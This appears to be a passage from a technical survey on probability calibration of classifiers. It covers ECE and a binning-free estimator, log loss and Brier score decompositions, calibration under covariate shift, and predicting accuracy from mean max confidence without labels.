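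Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They use some of the labelled test data to fit a correction that turns the model's outputs into better probabilities, then measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. No correction based on the outputs alone can reduce the expected loss by more than the true calibration error, so the measured reduction is, on average, a lower bound on that error. A better correction brings it closer to the true value. With an ordinary scoring rule, this method gives a squared error or a KL divergence. To get the more familiar absolute error, they use a scoring rule that changes with the model's prediction.

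They tested this on 176 two-class classifiers and 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, all for tabular data. The true calibration error is unknown for real data, so they fitted another model to each classifier's outputs and labels, and drew new labels from that model. With two classes, most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34%. With more classes, the existing kernel estimate was too high in 99% of trials, and the new method's estimate was too high in 5% to 10%.

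The new method avoids overestimates at the expense of missing some of the true error. It typically recovered 84% of the absolute error with two classes and 72% with more, but only 37% and 30% of the squared error. With two classes, ordinary ECE with 15 bins holding equal numbers of predictions was statistically tied with the default version of the new method. The case for replacing ECE is therefore stronger when the whole probability vector matters than when there are only two classes.

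Papers from 2025 and 2026 still describe ECE as the most widely used measure of calibration, though they treat its bias as established. It seems sensible to report ECE with an interval or a bias correction, alongside a proper scoring rule.

### Log loss and the Brier score

If the label is y and the model gives it probability q_y, the log loss is −log(q_y). The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Some researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, divide this sum by the number of classes, which makes the score ten times smaller on CIFAR-10.

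Both treat the label as if it were the truth, which with Hellinger distance led to overconfident predictions being optimal. Here it doesn't. If the true posterior is p, the expected scores are

log loss = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

Brier score = [1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²)] + [(p_1 − q_1)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²]

The Brier formula follows because the label for class k is 1 with probability p_k and 0 otherwise. Its average squared difference from q_k is its variance, p_k(1 − p_k), plus (p_k − q_k)². Summing the variances over the classes gives the first bracketed term. In both formulas, the first term depends only on the data, so no model can reduce it. The second term is zero if the model outputs the true posterior and positive otherwise.

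The table shows three models on inputs whose true posterior is (0.7, 0.3).

| Prediction | Log loss | KL divergence | Brier score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.632 | 0.022 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The irreducible part cancels when we compare two models, so we can use labels to tell which one is closer to the true posterior, but not how close it is. The Brier scores of the last two models differ by 0.06, and so do their squared errors. We can detect this difference with about 340 labels, at which point it is twice its typical chance error.

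Labels can be used to show that a model is close to the true posterior, but only when the classes are nearly certain. The squared Hellinger distance is at most half the KL divergence, which can't exceed the expected log loss because entropy is never negative. Apart from sampling error, an average log loss of 0.05 therefore limits the average squared distance to 0.025 and the average distance to 0.158. If two classes are equally likely for every input, the expected log loss is at least 0.693, so the limit on the average distance is at least 0.59, which is too loose to be useful.

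Log loss and the Brier score can disagree about which model is closer to the true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), one model outputs (1, 0) and another outputs (0.9, 0.1). The first model is better by the Brier score, with a squared error of 0.0002 against 0.0162, but worse by log loss, because its expected loss is infinite. Hellinger distance gives the same ranking as the Brier score here, at 0.071 for the first model and 0.156 for the second. Ovadia and colleagues list a drawback of each rule: log loss can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities, and the Brier score is insensitive to the predicted probabilities of rare events.

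Unlike ECE, a proper scoring rule doesn't reward a model for being uninformative. With two balanced classes, a model that always outputs the prior has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.5. A model with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 85% has a worse ECE, 0.05, but a better Brier score, 0.26.

However, scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable, because the irreducible part changes. If blurring a photograph lowers the true probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.7 in a two-class problem, the Brier score of a perfect model rises from 0.095 to 0.42. A rising score under covariate shift may mean that the model's probabilities are getting worse, the inputs are getting harder, or both.

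Inputs from unknown classes have no correct label among the K classes. One could still compute a Brier score by setting every class's target probability to zero, which gives q_1² + … + q_K². This is lowest when every class gets 1/K, which is a small argument for preferring the uniform distribution to the class prior on such inputs, but only for someone who accepts squared error as the loss. Log loss doesn't help choose between them because it uses only the probability of the correct class, and these inputs don't have one.

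### Calibration under covariate shift

In the best-known early comparison, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths each to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger for every method they tested, including temperature scaling.

Ensembles of ten networks did best overall, though five gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether the benefit came only from size, and these networks did no better under medium or strong distortion.

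The results were less consistent on data other than photographs. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference was the least accurate when the images were unaltered but had the best Brier score when they were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, shift was simulated by randomly replacing entries in the categorical columns. Under this shift, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

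Artificial distortions may not resemble the differences between a classifier's training data and new data. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) had already tested a more natural shift, using photographs of ages, breeds or species missing from the training data. A network misclassified some of these photographs with high confidence, even though its classes included the correct one.

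*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied natural shifts on a much larger scale, using 420 models trained for eight tasks with 2 to 345 classes. The shifts included new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples, wildlife cameras in other places, and drawings in place of photographs. Class frequencies also changed in four of the tasks, so the shifts in those tasks go beyond covariate shift in the strict sense.

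They compared five ways of training and ten ways of correcting the probabilities afterwards. Without a correction, the best training method combined two techniques that discourage extreme probabilities. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularization penalizes outputs that concentrate on one class. The combination was more reliable than either technique alone. It had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, and on two of the tasks its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

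Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a correction, the training method no longer made a consistent difference. Calibration then depended on whether the data used to fit the correction included unrelated images. Adding photographs of textures to the labelled fitting data, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

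The improvement often came with worse in-distribution calibration, and this trade-off was visible on five of the eight tasks. ECE is at least as large as the gap between MMC and accuracy, which may explain the trade-off. Suppose a network has an MMC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90 on familiar images, but 0.80 and 0.70 on shifted ones. Its ECE on the shifted images is at least 0.10. Lowering every confidence by 0.05 could reduce this to 0.05, but ECE on the familiar images would then be at least 0.05. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it is unlikely to calibrate the network on both populations unless the network's scores already separate them.

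Roschewitz and colleagues found two changes that helped on both familiar and shifted data. The first was to start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, instead of from random weights. A further test indicated that the benefit came from this earlier training, not the network's size. The second was to average three models. For these small ensembles, correcting each model before averaging gave the best calibration under shift, and adding textures often made calibration worse. Some of the improvement in the Brier score reflects higher accuracy, but ECE also improved.

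### Predicting accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated on a new population, its MMC there equals its accuracy. Because computing MMC doesn't require labels, a hospital could use it to estimate how accurate an X-ray classifier is on its own patients. However, the estimate can be off by as much as the ECE on those patients, which the hospital can't measure without labels.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar et al., 2021) compared MMC with true accuracy for 12 kinds of ImageNet network on six natural shifts, including sketches, video frames and a new set of ordinary photographs. The two differed by 0.092 on average, so the average ECE must have been at least that high. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed was much worse, with an error of 0.23. MMC's errors were below 0.05 on some of the photographic test sets and much larger on sketches and other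 artistic renditions.

Guillory and colleagues improved on this by using the fall in MMC to predict the fall in accuracy. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.76 and an MMC of 0.80 on familiar images, and an MMC of 0.65 on new ones. MMC alone predicts an accuracy of 0.65. MMC fell by 0.15, so the corrected prediction is 0.76 − 0.15, or 0.61. The correction assumes the network is equally overconfident on both populations. It reduced the average error to 0.072.

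Networks usually become more overconfident as the shift grows, so accuracy falls faster than MMC. Guillory and colleagues therefore used artificially distorted images with known labels to fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in MMC. This reduced the average error to 0.050. Methods based on the distance between the two sets of images did worse on natural shifts, although several had worked well on artificial ones.

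The method fails when the new images are hard in a way that confidence doesn't reflect. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that researchers chose because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Accuracy on it was 0.87 lower on average than on ordinary images. The accuracy estimate from MMC was off by 0.476, and the estimate from the fitted line was off by 0.389. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead of artificial ones lowered its error to 0.293, which is still too large to be useful in practice.

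The fitted line also had smaller failures. It did worse than plain MMC on two kinds of blur, and it gave no improvement for a network whose training data included heavily altered images, perhaps because artificial distortions were no longer out-of-distribution for that network.

No method that uses only a classifier's outputs can detect every drop in accuracy. Two hospitals could send a classifier identical images with different correct diagnoses, for instance because a new disease looks like an old one. The classifier would then give both hospitals the same outputs, but its accuracy would differ. Unknown classes are the extreme case, since accuracy on them is zero whatever the MMC. A fall in MMC is a useful warning that accuracy has probably dropped, but a stable MMC is weak evidence that it hasn't.

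### Which measure for which input

The table lists what each measure requires besides the model's outputs. AUROC requires no class labels, but it does require knowing which inputs are familiar. "Any with a true posterior" mostly means simulated data, or images with enough human votes for the vote shares to approximate the true probabilities.

| Measure | Labels | True posterior | Class prior | Unfamiliar inputs it suits |
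|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | No | No | Only to interpret the value | Unknown classes, empty regions |
| OCE | No | No | Yes | Empty regions and unknown classes, if the prior is the agreed target |
| AUROC | No | No | No | Unknown classes |
| Fall in MMC as a forecast of accuracy | Only for familiar inputs | No | No | Mild covariate shift |
| ECE | Yes | No | No | Covariate shift |
| Log loss, Brier score | Yes | No | No | Covariate shift |
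| Hellinger distance | No | Yes | No | Any with a true posterior |
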